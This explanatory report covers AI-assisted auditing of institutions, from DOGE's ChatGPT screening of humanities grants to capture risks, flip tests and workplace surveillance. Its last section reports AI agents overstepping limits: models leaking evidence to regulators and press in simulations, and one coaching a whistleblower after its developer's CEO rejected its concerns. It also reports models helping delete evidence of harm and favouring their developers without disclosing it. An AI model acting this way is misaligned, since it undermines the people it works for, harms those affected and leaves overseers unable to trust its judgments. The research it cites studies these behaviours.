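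| Answer | Conservative side | Liberal side |
|---|---:|---:|
| GPT, default | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| Llama, default | 0.59 | 0.70 |
| Gemini, default | 0.62 | 0.69 |
| Claude, default | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Grok, default | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| GPT, both sides | 0.68 | 0.69 |

Liberals liked the default answers from four of the five models more than conservatives did. Conservatives' general distrust of AI doesn't explain this well, since they liked the two-sided answer almost as much as liberals did. The lean also varied by issue. On school vouchers, most of the default answers were more popular with conservatives. Grok's answers were nearly balanced on average, but they leaned liberal on some issues and conservative on others.

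Stray and colleagues measured reactions to answers about policy, so the slant may not carry over to judgments about whether institutions keep their commitments. Still, their results support presenting competing interpretations. People's approval of the two-sided answer was less than 10% lower than their approval of an answer that took their own side. The drop was much larger on some issues, reaching 26% among conservatives on abortion, because some people objected to the other side being included at all.

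Equal approval would be a bad test for the factual part of an audit. If records show that a company missed its target, the finding is true even if only the company's critics approve of it. The researchers deliberately chose questions about values, and auditors should likewise use the method only to help with questions such as what "fair" might mean, not to establish facts such as how much the company paid.

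Using several models can also help. *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (2026) used Claude and Grok to judge the neutrality of encyclopedia articles, partly because earlier studies had reported different political leanings in the two models. The researchers gave the models a definition of neutrality based on Wikipedia's policy, then repeated the test without it on 100 pairs of articles to see how much the definition mattered. The officials who screened the US humanities grants took neither precaution.

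### The US humanities grants

In early April 2025, the US government cancelled more than 1,400 grants, worth over $100 million, from the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH), a federal agency that funds scholarship, museums and public history. President Trump had ordered agencies to end funding for diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI). Two young employees of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting body he had created that January, chose most of the grants to cut. Colleen McMahon (2026), the federal judge who heard the case, describes how they did it in her *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment*.

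NEH staff had already rated grants by their connection to DEI and related subjects. Justin Fox, a DOGE employee, wanted to find more grants to cancel among those the staff had marked "not applicable". He gave ChatGPT the short description of each grant and asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" He required it to begin with "Yes" or "No" and give an explanation in fewer than 120 characters. Fox didn't define DEI and later admitted he was unsure how ChatGPT interpreted the term. He and his colleague, Nate Cavanaugh, didn't read the grant applications.

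Rogelberg (2026) reports in *DOGE cancelled a $349,000 grant to replace a museum's HVAC* that ChatGPT flagged 1,057 of 1,163 grants (91%) and that DOGE kept only 42. On those figures, DOGE cancelled at least 64 of the 106 grants that ChatGPT had not flagged. An NEH official testified that Fox and Cavanaugh had made clear they also wanted to cancel grants that didn't fit the new administration's priorities.

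The answers were inconsistent even on nearly identical projects. Eleven of the grants involved heating and ventilation equipment, and ChatGPT flagged two of them as DEI. It flagged a new system at the High Point Museum in North Carolina on the grounds that better conditions would preserve the collection and so provide "greater access to diverse audiences". It flagged the other, at a museum in Vermont, for "addressing environmental sustainability", which isn't DEI by any usual definition.

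Other flags were equally hard to defend. ChatGPT linked DEI to old radio recordings of the Boston Pops orchestra, a Dutch colonial house in Albany and an edition of ancient Roman laws. It also flagged a documentary about Jewish women's slave labour during the Holocaust, on the grounds that the film amplified marginalised voices. The film's subject has some connection with what people usually call DEI, and Fox defended the classification when lawyers questioned him.

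This test used an imposed standard, since neither the NEH nor its grantees had promised to avoid DEI. The law that created the agency instead directs it to support work that reflects "the diversity and richness of our American cultural heritage", including the culture of minority communities. An auditor who compared the grants with that purpose would have counted a project to digitise African-American newspapers as fulfilling it, but ChatGPT's "Yes" on the same project became a reason to cancel it.

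A consistency audit of the grantees would have checked whether they were doing the work they had proposed. The NEH had cancelled grants on that basis before, but very rarely. An official who had worked there for about two decades could remember only "a couple" of cancellations, and the examples he recalled involved grantees who had not complied with the terms of their grants.

### The ruling of 7 May 2026

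McMahon ruled for the scholarly associations and writers who had sued, on three main grounds. The cancellations violated the First Amendment's protection of free speech because the government had withdrawn money from private speakers over views it associated with them. They also violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection by singling out grants for their connection with characteristics such as race, sex and religion. And DOGE had no legal authority to cancel the agency's grants.

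The government replied that it doesn't have to pay for every kind of speech. McMahon accepted the principle but found that it didn't apply. In the earlier cases the government cited, Congress had set the limits on what a programme would fund. Here Congress had set no limit on DEI, and had asked the agency to support much of the work that DOGE treated as objectionable. So under the ruling, governments can still test grants against outside standards, but they must have the authority to set those standards and must respect the Constitution.

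The government also suggested that any classification by viewpoint came from ChatGPT. McMahon rejected this, writing that ChatGPT was "the Government's chosen instrument". DOGE had picked the tool, written the question and adopted the answers. The government couldn't name any grant that Fox had spared because he disagreed with ChatGPT's reasoning. McMahon compared the argument to a lawyer blaming AI for invented citations in a brief.

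She added that it didn't matter whether the classifications made sense, because DOGE had set out to remove grants it associated with disfavoured ideas, and a more accurate tool would not have made that lawful. The Free Speech Center's *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities* suggests that her reasoning about ChatGPT could influence other AI cases. But her decision is that of a single trial judge, and other courts don't have to follow it.

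The NEH had begun restoring the grants by the end of June 2026. The government appealed on 6 July, and the case was still open in late August, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Authors Guild v. National Endowment for the Humanities*.

### Texas A&M's course audit

The Texas A&M University System began with something closer to a consistency audit. In September 2025, a lesson on gender identity at its main campus caused a political row that led to a professor's dismissal and the university president's resignation. Officials said the problem was that the course didn't match its catalogue description, and they promised to audit courses at all 12 of the system's universities so that students would know what they were signing up for. A catalogue description is a commitment to students, so it is reasonable to check whether courses match it.

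Internal emails obtained by The Texas Tribune show staff using AI to search course descriptions and syllabuses for words that might raise concerns under new rules on teaching about race and gender. This kind of search can't show whether a course matches its description. A search for "feminism" would flag a course called "Feminist Theory" that discusses feminism every week, even though the course matches its description. It would also miss a statistics course that drops half of the topics it promised students.

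The tool also gave unstable answers. Korry Castillo, the university system's chief strategy officer, asked how many courses at one of the universities discussed feminism, and got a different number each time she reworded the question. Some variation may be legitimate, since more courses will mention feminism than discuss it at length. But without the exact wording of each query, nobody can tell how much of the variation came from the software. Castillo told colleagues that she would share search terms in person or by phone instead of by email, and the university system did not give the newspaper a list.

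A spokesman for the system said it was still testing the tool and that people would make all decisions about courses. But reviewers will see only the courses that the search returned. If the search terms cover only race and gender, a careful reviewer can remove false flags but won't find the statistics course.

At Texas State University, which belongs to a different system, administrators flagged 280 courses and told staff to remove wording that the administrators didn't consider neutral. They supplied a prompt for an AI writing assistant to find language that "signals advocacy" and suggest three replacements. They also suggested changing titles such as "Combating Racism in Healthcare" to ones like "Race and Public Health in America". If the original title was accurate and a lecturer changed it but taught the same course, students would know less about what to expect and the catalogue would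 be less consistent with the teaching.

### Separating the tool's failures from the question's

One way to separate these failures is to imagine asking a better tool the same question. A better model would probably not have connected Boston Pops recordings or a Dutch colonial house with DEI, and it would have treated the eleven heating projects more alike. But it might still have flagged the Holocaust documentary and the African-American newspapers, because Fox asked whether each grant related to DEI "at all". DOGE would then have cancelled a more coherent set of grants for the same unlawful reason. In Texas, a perfect search for feminism would return the same number however Castillo worded the same question, but it still would not test whether courses matched the catalogue.

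If Fox had supplied a definition and allowed "unclear" as an answer, the same version of ChatGPT might have flagged far fewer grants. If he had asked whether each grantee had delivered the work it promised, he would have had to give it progress reports instead of one-paragraph descriptions, and a grantee could have disputed a mistaken flag by showing the work. Changing the question would have changed what the officials were auditing, which a better model could not do.

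Some errors have both causes. McMahon suggested that ChatGPT might have inferred from the repeated requests that the officials wanted reasons to call grants DEI, and supplied them to please. Chatbots do tend to agree with their users, and asking whether something relates "at all" to a topic invites a yes. But she offered this only as a possibility, and Fox's results can't confirm or rule it out because he used the same wording for every grant.

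Researchers could measure how much each cause contributed, because the plaintiffs filed Fox's spreadsheet as evidence. They could run the same descriptions through the same model with a definition of DEI, then through a stronger model with Fox's original question, and count how many flags disappear each time. They could then repeat both tests, asking instead whether a grant is unrelated to DEI, to see how many flags depended on the wording alone.

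## Who controls the auditor?

An auditor can be accurate in every finding and still serve somebody's interests. *Capture* means control of an auditor by a party with an interest in its results. That party may pay for the audit, choose the targets, write the standard, supply the AI model, hold the data or decide what to publish. AI makes some forms of capture easier, because changing the standard an AI system applies can take as little as editing one sentence, whereas a team of human auditors has to be persuaded, and a few may object or resign.

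### Who pays

Firms that rate companies often sell them other services. In 2019, the credit-rating agencies Moody's and S&P bought businesses that issue ESG ratings. In *Do Commercial Ties Influence ESG Ratings?*, Xuanbo Li, Yun Lou and Liandong Zhang found that after these acquisitions, companies already paying the two agencies for credit ratings received higher ESG ratings. The increase was larger for companies that gave the agencies more business, and the inflated ratings were worse at predicting later ESG news.

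An AI auditor could please paying clients by choosing a more cautious setting for its software, without altering individual verdicts. Suppose the companies in an audit have broken 100 commitments. On one setting, the software catches 80 of them and raises 40 false flags. On a more cautious setting, it catches 20 and raises one false flag. The auditor could truthfully advertise the cautious setting as 95% precise, and its clients would be glad that 80 broken commitments had gone unreported.

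The EU has begun to regulate conflicts of interest in ESG ratings, and the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) supervises the rating firms directly. According to the law firm Linklaters, the EU's ESG Ratings Regulation has applied since 2 July 2026, and all but small firms had until 2 August to notify ESMA that they wished to continue and until 2 November to apply for authorisation or recognition. A&O Shearman's *Delegated Regulations on transparency and integrity of ESG rating activities* (2026) summarises two further sets of rules, which specify what the firms must disclose and how they must separate ratings from their other business.

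These rules address the conflict that Li and colleagues measured, though it is too early to know how well they work. They don't stop a company from paying for its own rating, and they let the rating firm choose its method.

### Who writes the standard

In March 2025, the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) began using AI to screen grants and job descriptions for conflicts with President Trump's executive orders on DEI and "gender ideology". According to The Story Exchange's summary of a report by the magazine WIRED, the main supplier was Palantir, a data-analysis company that received $35 million from HHS. WIRED named a second supplier, the start-up Credal AI.

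The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, described the screening in *Grants Management*, released on 3 December 2026. Two HHS agencies, one serving children and families and the other older and disabled people, used an AI tool to search awards and applications for concepts in the orders. HHS leaders then decided which awards to change or end. As with the humanities grants, the standard was imposed.

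The public learned of the screening from the inventory of AI uses that an executive order requires HHS to publish each year. According to FedScoop's *HHS’s reported AI uses soar, including pilots to address staff ‘shortage’*, the 2025 inventory listed two tools for finding job descriptions and grants that conflicted with the orders behind the screening. It named Palantir as the supplier of both and gave efficiency as the reason for using them. The inventory rule did bring the screening to light, but only after it had gone on for months. Critics also complained that the department had left many fields blank or marked them as too sensitive to publish.

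The inventory can also trigger safeguards. If an agency labels a use "high impact", it must test the tool before using it, monitor its effects and, where appropriate, let people appeal. FedScoop's *Fewer than 1% of HHS’s AI uses are ‘high impact’* reports that HHS gave that label to two of its nearly 450 uses. Neither was a grant-screening tool. The label covers only tools whose output is "a principal basis" for a decision with significant effects. HHS used that wording to exempt two tools that process information about migrant children.

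An agency could make the same argument about grants, since its leaders make the final decisions. But, as with the Texas course search, they may review only what the software flags. If it flags 50 of 5,000 grants and the leaders cancel 40, the software has effectively exempted the other 4,950 from review, even though people made all the cancellations.

The White House budget office has considered a tool for the whole government. Its director, Russell Vought, told Congress in 2026 that the office was working on technology, including AI, to help agencies keep grants in line with the president's agenda. He said officials would still make the decisions and policy objectives "would be different from administration to administration", according to FedScoop's *OMB eyes AI tool to flag grants*. Voters reasonably expect a new government to change what it funds, within the limits Congress sets. But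 the next administration could inherit the same software and replace the list of unwanted ideas with its own. The tool could then flag a grantee under both presidents even if the grantee had done exactly the work it promised.

Outsiders can't check how an agency applied a standard they haven't seen. Several research agencies disclosed the search terms they had used to find grants only after University of California researchers sued, according to the University of Florida's *Inside the Federal Keywords that Canceled Billions in Research Funding* (2026).

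### A more conventional audit by the same department

In May 2026, HHS started Audit Enforcement and Risk Oversight (AERO), a programme that uses AI to read audits done by others. States, charities, universities and other bodies that spend at least $1 million of federal money a year must submit an annual audit. HHS is analysing at least five years of these audits from all 50 states. It reports that some grantees have left serious weaknesses in their financial controls unfixed for five years or more, and that hundreds have not submitted an audit they owed. HHS can withhold payments, end awards or bar a grantee from future funding.

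AERO also tests grantees against an imposed standard, but a much better one than the DEI screen. Congress passed the audit law, grantees knew about it when they took the money, and whether an audit is late doesn't depend on who is president. Gustav Chiarello, who runs the programme, told the Associated Press that the department uses ChatGPT and other AI tools. When asked what would happen if the tools made mistakes, he replied that officials were evaluating public reports, not uncovering new information, according to the version of the story in Newsday. Relying on public reports helps because a state can compare a flag with its own audit, but it doesn't prevent the tools from making mistakes.

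HHS could still apply a fair standard unfairly. Critics quoted in the same article say the administration has aimed most of its anti-fraud efforts at states run by Democrats. The administration has also admitted a major mistake in data it used to help justify an investigation of New York's Medicaid programme, which provides public health insurance. AERO reads audits from every state, which is an improvement, but HHS still decides which states to penalise. It could answer the critics by publishing, for each state, the number of overdue audits and unresolved findings alongside the penalties it imposed.

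Lawyers have raised a different objection. HHS introduced AERO with a press release and letters to governors instead of a formal rule, and the National Law Review warns that findings against a state's Medicaid agency could affect hospitals that had nothing to do with the problem. Those hospitals could lose money even if their own accounts were perfect.

### Who holds the data and who publishes the results

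An institution can weaken an audit by withholding records. FedScoop's *Agencies largely stonewall GAO on audit of DOGE’s data practices* (2026) reports that when GAO spent 18 months auditing how DOGE handled federal data, four agencies gave it incomplete information and two did not engage with it. GAO could not determine whether the public's data had been safe. A journalist with an AI model usually lacks even GAO's legal powers to demand records.

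Control of data can also give an auditor too much power over the people it audits. The US housing department planned to launch an AI tool on 30 September 2026 to collect the invoice or contract behind every payment its grantees make. The department gives out about $77 billion a year and says it doesn't know how grantees spend the money, so it has a good reason to want these records. But FedScoop's *HUD eyes AI tool to review grant spending. Housing advocates have concerns* (2026) reports that the tool was missing from the department's AI inventory a week before the launch date, and that none of the dozens of housing organisations FedScoop contacted had heard of it. Experts also worried that small grantees could not afford to contest the tool's mistakes.

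Someone still has to approve an audit's results after the data have been collected and analysed. The World Bank used to rank countries by how easy it was to do business in them. In 2021, investigators hired by the bank concluded that its leaders had pressed staff to improve China's position in the 2018 ranking while the bank was seeking more capital from its member countries. China ranked 78th in the published version, instead of 85th. Kristalina Georgieva, who had been the bank's chief executive, rejected the findings about her. The bank stopped publishing the rankings. A better model for analysing business regulations would not have prevented the alleged pressure, because it came after staff had calculated the result.

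### The company that supplies the model

An auditor who rents an AI model depends on a company with its own reputation to protect. That company may be the one being audited, as in the study of AI companies' White House pledges. In February 2025, xAI's head of engineering acknowledged a change to the instructions of its chatbot, Grok. The change blocked sources that accused Donald Trump or Elon Musk, xAI's founder, of spreading misinformation.

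*Corporate Loyalty* (Finke and Casper, 2026) tested for less obvious favouritism. Finke and Casper gave 21 models from seven companies 206 negative news stories about those companies and asked open-ended questions, such as how the story reflected on the company. Other models scored how favourable each answer was, from 1 to 5. Finke and Casper then estimated each company's partiality, meaning how much more favourably its models discussed its own bad news, after adjusting for how bad each story was and how positive each model was in general. A partiality of 1 would mean that answers got the best possible score when they were about the model's own company and the worst when they were about any other.

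| Developer | Partiality | Points on the 1-to-5 scale |
|---|---:|---:|
| xAI | 0.148 | 0.59 |
| DeepSeek | 0.082 | 0.33 |
| Anthropic | 0.047 | 0.19 |
| OpenAI | 0.036 | 0.14 |
| Alibaba | 0.004 | 0.02 |
| Meta | −0.003 | −0.01 |
| Google | −0.011 | −0.04 |

The evidence of favouritism is strong for the first four companies and absent for the other three. The newest model from each of the four was among that company's least biased, which may be because the models have really improved or because they are better at recognising a test. Finke and Casper could not tell whether the companies had trained the favouritism deliberately, produced it by accident or done neither.

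Claude models also questioned whether a story was genuine more often when it was about Anthropic, their developer. A keyword search found signs of this doubt in 22% of answers about Anthropic and 9% of answers about other companies. A model that did this in an audit could dismiss sound evidence against its developer as fake.

*Value Leakage* (Betley, Treutlein and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which a user considering an investment asks how likely the AI bubble is to pop, and only the company's name changes between versions. Claude models gave a lower probability when the investment was in Anthropic than when it was in OpenAI. GPT models showed no bias, and Gemini 3.1 Pro leaned slightly against Google. The researchers developed their tests mainly on Claude, so the results don't rank the developers fairly. Claude's explanations often mentioned a conflict of interest but rarely disclosed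 that the estimate was biased, so a user who read them would not have known to correct it.

Favouritism is less consistent when models grade text. Finke and Casper found no sign that the models scoring the answers favoured their own developers. Betley and colleagues did find bias when they had two coding agents grade answers that all came from one model but carried false labels. Anthropic's Claude Code gave higher scores to answers labelled as Claude's than to those labelled as GPT's, and OpenAI's Codex did the reverse on one of two sets. Telling the agents to be fair removed the bias in Claude Code but not in Codex, so removing the labels would be a safer fix.

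A model may also recognise its own style in unlabelled text. *Play Favorites* (2025) found that GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave their own answers higher scores than their quality justified. These models are old, but if the effect persists in newer ones, a company could gain an advantage by drafting its sustainability report with the auditor's model.

### The flip test

An auditor can look for favouritism with a *flip test*, which changes the organisation's name in an otherwise identical case to see whether the verdict changes. *When Names Change Verdicts* (Basu and Chakraborty, 2026) defines the *flip rate* as the share of cases in which the verdict changes.

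Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a model favours its developer, Northstar, over a competitor, Eastlake (both invented). The auditor writes 200 cases, each with a promise and some evidence, and runs every case twice, once with each company's name.

| | Eastlake "kept" | Eastlake "broken" |
|---|---:|---:|
| **Northstar "kept"** | 120 | 18 |
| **Northstar "broken"** | 4 | 58 |

The verdict changed in 22 of the 200 cases (11%). In 18 of those, the change favoured Northstar, and in four it favoured Eastlake. On identical evidence, the model therefore judged that Northstar had broken 62 promises and Eastlake 76. If the name made no difference, a split at least as uneven as 18 to 4 would occur about 0.4% of the time.

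The direction of the changes matters because an auditor who reported only how many verdicts changed could mistake an erratic model for a biased one. Basu and Chakraborty found that about 5% of decisions changed when they altered only punctuation or single words. At that rate, 10 of the 200 verdicts would change by chance, with about half going each way.

Experiments on 11 models changed people's names, credentials and the wording of facts, but not the names of organisations. Changing the prestige of a source flipped 5.8% of decisions on average, barely more than the random variation, but 22.6% in finance. In one case, a model's advice on a share went from "buy" to "hold" when the source was a retail investor's blog instead of JP Morgan's top analyst, though the company's figures were the same. An audit could have a similar problem if a model gave more weight to a famous company's account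 than to a small charity's.

Basu and Chakraborty also had models extract the facts from each case, then applied fixed rules to those facts to decide it. This lowered the flip rate for seven of nine models, with a median reduction of 49%. But GPT-5.2's rate rose from 3.7% to 6.2%, probably because the model extracted the facts inconsistently.

Flip tests are harder with real companies. Swapping the company's name may make the case contradict the model's training data, and that mismatch, rather than the name itself, may change the model's answer. Product names and places can also identify a company after the auditor has removed its name. And a flip test can't detect a bias that affects every organisation equally. *A Detailed Study on LLM Biases Concerning Corporate Social Responsibility* (2025) found that all five models it tested consistently rated social responsibility initiatives and collaboration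 on environmental goals highly. If an auditor asked such a model what a vague green promise required, the answer could reflect the model's own standard, and swapping the names would not reveal it.

### Accurate findings about opponents only

A model that passes every flip test can still be part of a biased audit if someone uses it mostly on opponents. Suppose a country has 100 towns run by the governing party and 100 run by the opposition, and ten in each group have broken a spending promise. The government audits all the opposition towns and ten of its own. If its own ten are typical, it will find ten broken promises among its opponents and one among its allies. All 11 findings would be true, and no town could overturn its finding on appeal, but the public would think the opposition was ten times worse.

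The bias is visible once the auditor publishes how many towns it examined in each group, because the rate is 10% in both. But an auditor may have a good reason to examine one group more closely, such as a history of missing accounts, so unequal attention doesn't prove bad faith. Critics need to know whether the auditor applied the same criterion to its allies.

US courts can treat selective auditing by the government as unlawful. According to the law firm Epstein Becker Green, a district court held in a case about grants cancelled over DEI that scrutinising only grants from the Biden years was discrimination by political association. Private auditors aren't restricted in this way, so a campaign group can examine only oil companies and a newspaper can examine only the party it dislikes. Readers therefore have to ask who else the auditor checked.

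### Remedies and their limits

Using several auditors makes it harder for one interested party to control the result. Finke and Casper suggest that journalists and researchers either use AI from more than one company on political topics or use no AI at all. This helps against favouritism towards a particular developer, but not against a bias that all the models share. Competition can make matters worse if the audited company chooses its auditor, because it can hire the most lenient one. ESG rating agencies disagree so much that a company can often find a flattering score to quote. It would be better for someone other than the audited company to assign the auditors, and for all of them to publish their results, including any disagreements.

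Outsiders can repeat an audit if its methods are open. The auditor would need to publish the standard, the exact instructions to the model, the model's version, the list of targets and all the verdicts, including those that cleared someone. Companies could use these details to polish their wording before the next audit. To limit this, the auditor could give the instructions to an independent body beforehand and publish them afterwards. This would also show that nobody had changed the standard after seeing the results.

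Random selection, as in Brazil's lottery, prevents an auditor from singling out its enemies. It also spends time on institutions that probably did nothing wrong, so an auditor might choose half its targets by lottery and half by risk, and report the two halves separately. AI can examine every institution, but if it raises 1,350 flags and the staff can investigate only 100, someone has to choose the 100, and could choose only opponents. The auditor should therefore draw lots among flags of similar seriousness. However, a lottery doesn't correct a bad standard, and HHS would still have been screening grants for DEI if it had chosen them at random.

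The public can check an auditor's work if it has access to the same tools and records. Aides to Senator Ted Cruz searched descriptions of science grants from the Biden years for 699 terms, including "women" and "segregation", and he presented the results as $2 billion of politically radical research. After Cruz released the list, reporters at ProPublica used one of the models behind ChatGPT to evaluate all 3,500 descriptions, which a newsroom would have struggled to read a few years earlier. The reporters could do this only because the descriptions were public. Even with a better model, they could not repeat the housing department's analysis of its grantees' spending without the invoices.

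## When does auditing an institution become surveillance of people?

An audit becomes surveillance when it collects more information about individuals than it needs to test the institution's commitments. This can easily happen because the best evidence of an institution's conduct is often in staff messages, meeting notes, payments and personal records rather than in public documents. The people in those records usually had no part in making the commitments. AI increases this risk because a model can read all of their messages instead of a small sample.

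### How far an audit reaches

The table arranges audits from the least to the most intrusive.

| Evidence | What an auditor could test | What it reveals about individuals |
|---|---|---|
| Published text | Whether two company reports contradict each other | Statements by named executives |
| Outside records, such as loans, fines and staff reviews | Whether a bank finances companies it promised to exclude | Some named officials, and reviewers whom an employer might recognise |
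| Internal totals, such as pay by job and sex | Whether men and women earn the same for the same work | Very little, if the groups are large |
| Selected internal files | Whether analysts covered ESG factors in their notes | How particular people did their jobs |
| Continuous monitoring of messages, calls and screens | Whether managers treat staff with respect from day to day | Friendships, illnesses, job searches, union activity and much else |

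Less intrusive evidence is sometimes more reliable. To test DWS's claim that every investment team used its rating tool, an auditor would ideally have had a log of how often each team opened the tool. The log would have been more reliable than a search of analysts' emails for mentions of the tool, and would have revealed much less about the analysts.

Vague values push auditors towards more personal records. Almost any message could bear on a promise to treat workers fairly, so an auditor could use that promise to justify collecting everything. It would be better for auditors to state in advance which records would show whether the promise was kept, start with the least personal ones, and open a named person's files only when a specific flag makes it necessary.

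### How employers monitor messages

Many employers already use software that scans staff emails and chats for signs of harassment, leaks or fraud. A typical system scores each message and sends the most worrying ones to a reviewer. CNBC reported in February 2024 that one supplier, Aware, had Walmart, Delta and Starbucks as clients and held data on about 20 billion interactions by more than 3 million employees. Its analytics tool reported on groups of staff without naming anyone, but a separate tool could identify individuals. Industry rules require US brokerage firms to review their staff's business messages.

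Suppliers seldom publish error rates that outsiders have checked, and research on similar classifiers gives some reason for caution. In 2019, Maarten Sap and colleagues found that models trained on widely used hate-speech data were up to twice as likely to label tweets offensive if they were in African American English. Modern language models handle context much better, but they lack the history that would show that insults between two longtime colleagues are affectionate. Misconduct is also rare, so most flags can be wrong, as can happen when auditing for broken commitments.

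Monitoring may also fail to make people behave better. A 2022 meta-analysis of 94 samples of workers, by Daniel Ravid and colleagues, found that electronic monitoring increased stress, with no evidence that it improved performance. Workers had better attitudes where employers were open about the monitoring and kept it less invasive. In an experiment by Chase Thiel and colleagues with about 200 US employees, those told they were under surveillance while completing tasks were more likely to cheat. The researchers suggest that people who feel watched feel less responsible for their behaviour. Most of this evidence predates AI that can read every message, so the effects could now be larger or smaller.

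Monitoring can also damage the evidence an auditor needs. In September 2022, 16 Wall Street firms agreed to pay the SEC more than $1.1 billion because staff, some of them senior, had discussed business on personal devices and the firms had not kept the messages. An AI system that audited the firms' official email would have missed those conversations. Some of the employees may have texted simply because it was convenient, but staff who fear the software have another reason to avoid official channels.

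### What the law allows

Under European law, people keep some privacy at work. In *Bărbulescu v. Romania* (2017), the European Court of Human Rights ruled that Romania's judges had failed to protect the privacy of an engineer whose employer had read messages to his fiancée and brother on an account he had opened for customer enquiries. The judges should have asked, among other things, whether he knew about the monitoring beforehand, how much the employer had read and whether a less intrusive method would have worked. The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, also requires employers to have a legal basis for monitoring and to collect no more data than they need. Consent rarely provides that basis, because few employees feel free to refuse.

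Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned AI that infers workers' emotions, except for medical or safety reasons. It classes AI that monitors and evaluates workers' behaviour as high-risk, which brings duties such as human oversight and informing staff. Those duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the European Commission proposed in November 2025 to delay them until as late as December 2027. A separate directive forbids delivery apps and similar platforms from processing their workers' private conversations. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write it into national law.

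The United States has no comparable general law. The Electronic Communications Privacy Act of 1986 restricts intercepting messages, but it exempts monitoring done with consent or in the ordinary course of business. Employers usually obtain consent by making it a condition of using their systems. New York requires private employers that monitor email, calls or internet use to tell new staff in writing, but an employee who objects may have no option except to leave.

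Other US laws protect particular kinds of speech. The National Labor Relations Act protects most private-sector workers who discuss pay and conditions with one another, so an employer can't lawfully use AI to spy on union organising. An SEC rule bars anyone from obstructing people who want to report possible securities violations. An audit for "disloyal" messages could easily violate both. Even so, a company with offices in Dallas and Berlin might lawfully run an audit in Dallas that German law would forbid.

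### China's "Zero Trust" system

Chinese authorities went much further with an anti-corruption system that its researchers called "Zero Trust". The Chinese Academy of Sciences and the Communist Party's internal control bodies developed it to check public servants, according to the South China Morning Post's February 2019 article *Is China's corruption-busting AI system 'Zero Trust' being turned off*. The system could search more than 150 protected government databases and map officials' social relationships. It looked for signs of corruption such as a jump in savings, a new car, or a bid for a government contract in the name of an official, a relative or a friend. It could also use satellite images to check whether a village had received the road the government had paid for.

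The software then estimated how likely each event was to be corrupt and alerted the authorities if the estimate passed a set level. Disciplinary officials had spent many hours labelling suspicious patterns to train the software. A researcher said the system was usually right but not very good at explaining its conclusions, so people had to work closely with it.

Zero Trust reportedly caught 8,721 officials after 2012, in a trial that covered 30 counties and cities, or about 1% of China's administrative area. Some went to prison, but most kept their jobs after a warning or minor punishment. The South China Morning Post does not report how many officials the system wrongly flagged, or how many friends and relatives had their records searched. The system checked officials against the law and party discipline, which are imposed standards rather than commitments the officials made themselves,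 and their friends and relatives had made no commitments.

By 2019, three local governments in Hunan province had stopped using the system. One researcher said they "may not feel quite comfortable with the new technology", and the newspaper asked in its headline whether the system was too efficient. Corrupt officials had an obvious motive to get rid of it, but the local governments did not comment, so their reasons are uncertain. Some officials elsewhere objected that no law or regulation authorised a machine to search sensitive databases, which would be a sound objection even from a corrupt official.

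China's newer systems focus more on transactions. In early 2026, its economic planning agency and seven other bodies issued guidelines on AI in public bidding. StratNews Global's *Xi Pushes AI to Root Out Bidding Corruption* reports that such systems are meant to flag suspicious documents, look for signs of bid-rigging and supervise the committees that review bids. In Zhejiang province, investigators detained an administrator of state assets, Feng Jiang, in January 2025 after AI flagged several tenders. They found that he had taken bribes from bidders to pay off committee members, according to The Standard's *China enlists AI to sniff out corruption in public bidding*. That account came from state television, which is more likely to report successes than false alarms.

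A tender is a public act, so checking it intrudes less on private life than searching an official's savings. But the party's ambitions still go beyond tenders. *AI, big data to be deployed to fight graft* (Yang, 2026) reports that, after a meeting in January 2026, the party's top anti-corruption body promoted the use of digital technology in disciplinary inspection. The body also called for the use of technology to be regulated and based on law, the point on which critics had faulted Zero Trust.

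### When an AI agent finds wrongdoing by accident

An AI agent with access to a company's files may come across apparent wrongdoing while doing another task. In May 2025, Anthropic described such a case in its system card, or safety report, for Claude Opus 4. In a simulation, the model was managing information at a drug company when a user asked it a loosely related question. It found evidence that executives planned to hide 55 serious adverse events in a clinical trial. Before the user could intervene, it emailed the US drug regulator and a government inspector general, and copied in the SEC's whistleblower office and the news organisation ProPublica.

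The model's instructions had told it to "act boldly in service of your values" and to follow its conscience even when that conflicted with routine procedures. Anthropic observed similar but less extreme actions with subtler instructions. The company wrote that such reporting was perhaps right in principle but could go wrong if the model had incomplete or misleading information. After a public backlash, covered in VentureBeat's *Anthropic faces backlash to Claude 4 Opus behavior*, the Anthropic researcher Sam Bowman said that the behaviour did not occur in normal use and required unusual instructions and unusually free access to tools.

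Later Claude models still show some of the tendency. The system card for Claude Opus 4.7, as quoted in *AIs as Whistleblowers*, reports whistleblowing only in scenarios where an organisation was deliberately concealing serious harm. It calls the behaviour unintended and advises against giving the model powerful tools where it may see what looks like serious institutional wrongdoing. Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 still includes whistleblowing, defined as "unprompted leaking to expose wrongdoing", in its tests for misalignment. It scores each model on about 4,100 simulated investigations covering many kinds of behaviour.

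Models from different companies differ in how often they disclose wrongdoing. *Why did my model do that?* describes a test in which Kimi K2.5 did so at a substantial rate and DeepSeek v3.2 never did. Kimi's disclosure rate was 29% when the recipient was a reporter and 23% when it was a regulator, but higher when the recipient had money at stake. Removing the ethical content from the scenario reduced disclosure more than any other change, although Kimi most often cited a reason other than ethics. An employer therefore can't predict when an agent will report wrongdoing just by asking the agent.

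An agent can also act through a person. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic published four more failures from simulations, including one in which an agent coached people to disclose confidential information. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2026) reported that Claude had raised concerns about an apparent cover-up with a simulated version of Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who reviewed the evidence and rejected the concerns. Claude then helped an employee challenge the company and advised her on how to blow the whistle. Aengus Lynch, the lead researcher, called this "clearly an example of AI out of control", even if Claude's motives were ethical.

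The opposite failure, in which an AI helps conceal wrongdoing, is just as relevant to surveillance. *I must delete the evidence* (2026) tested models in a scenario where a company tells an AI agent to monitor its employees' messages. The agent sees an employee tell a colleague that she has found evidence of fraud and will confront the chief executive before going to the authorities. The chief executive harms her and asks the agent to delete the evidence. Some of the models tested went along with the cover-up. The scenario is extreme, and models may act differently when they suspect a test, but it shows why message monitoring is most dangerous to whistleblowers when the wrongdoer controls it.

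### Should agents be allowed to report?

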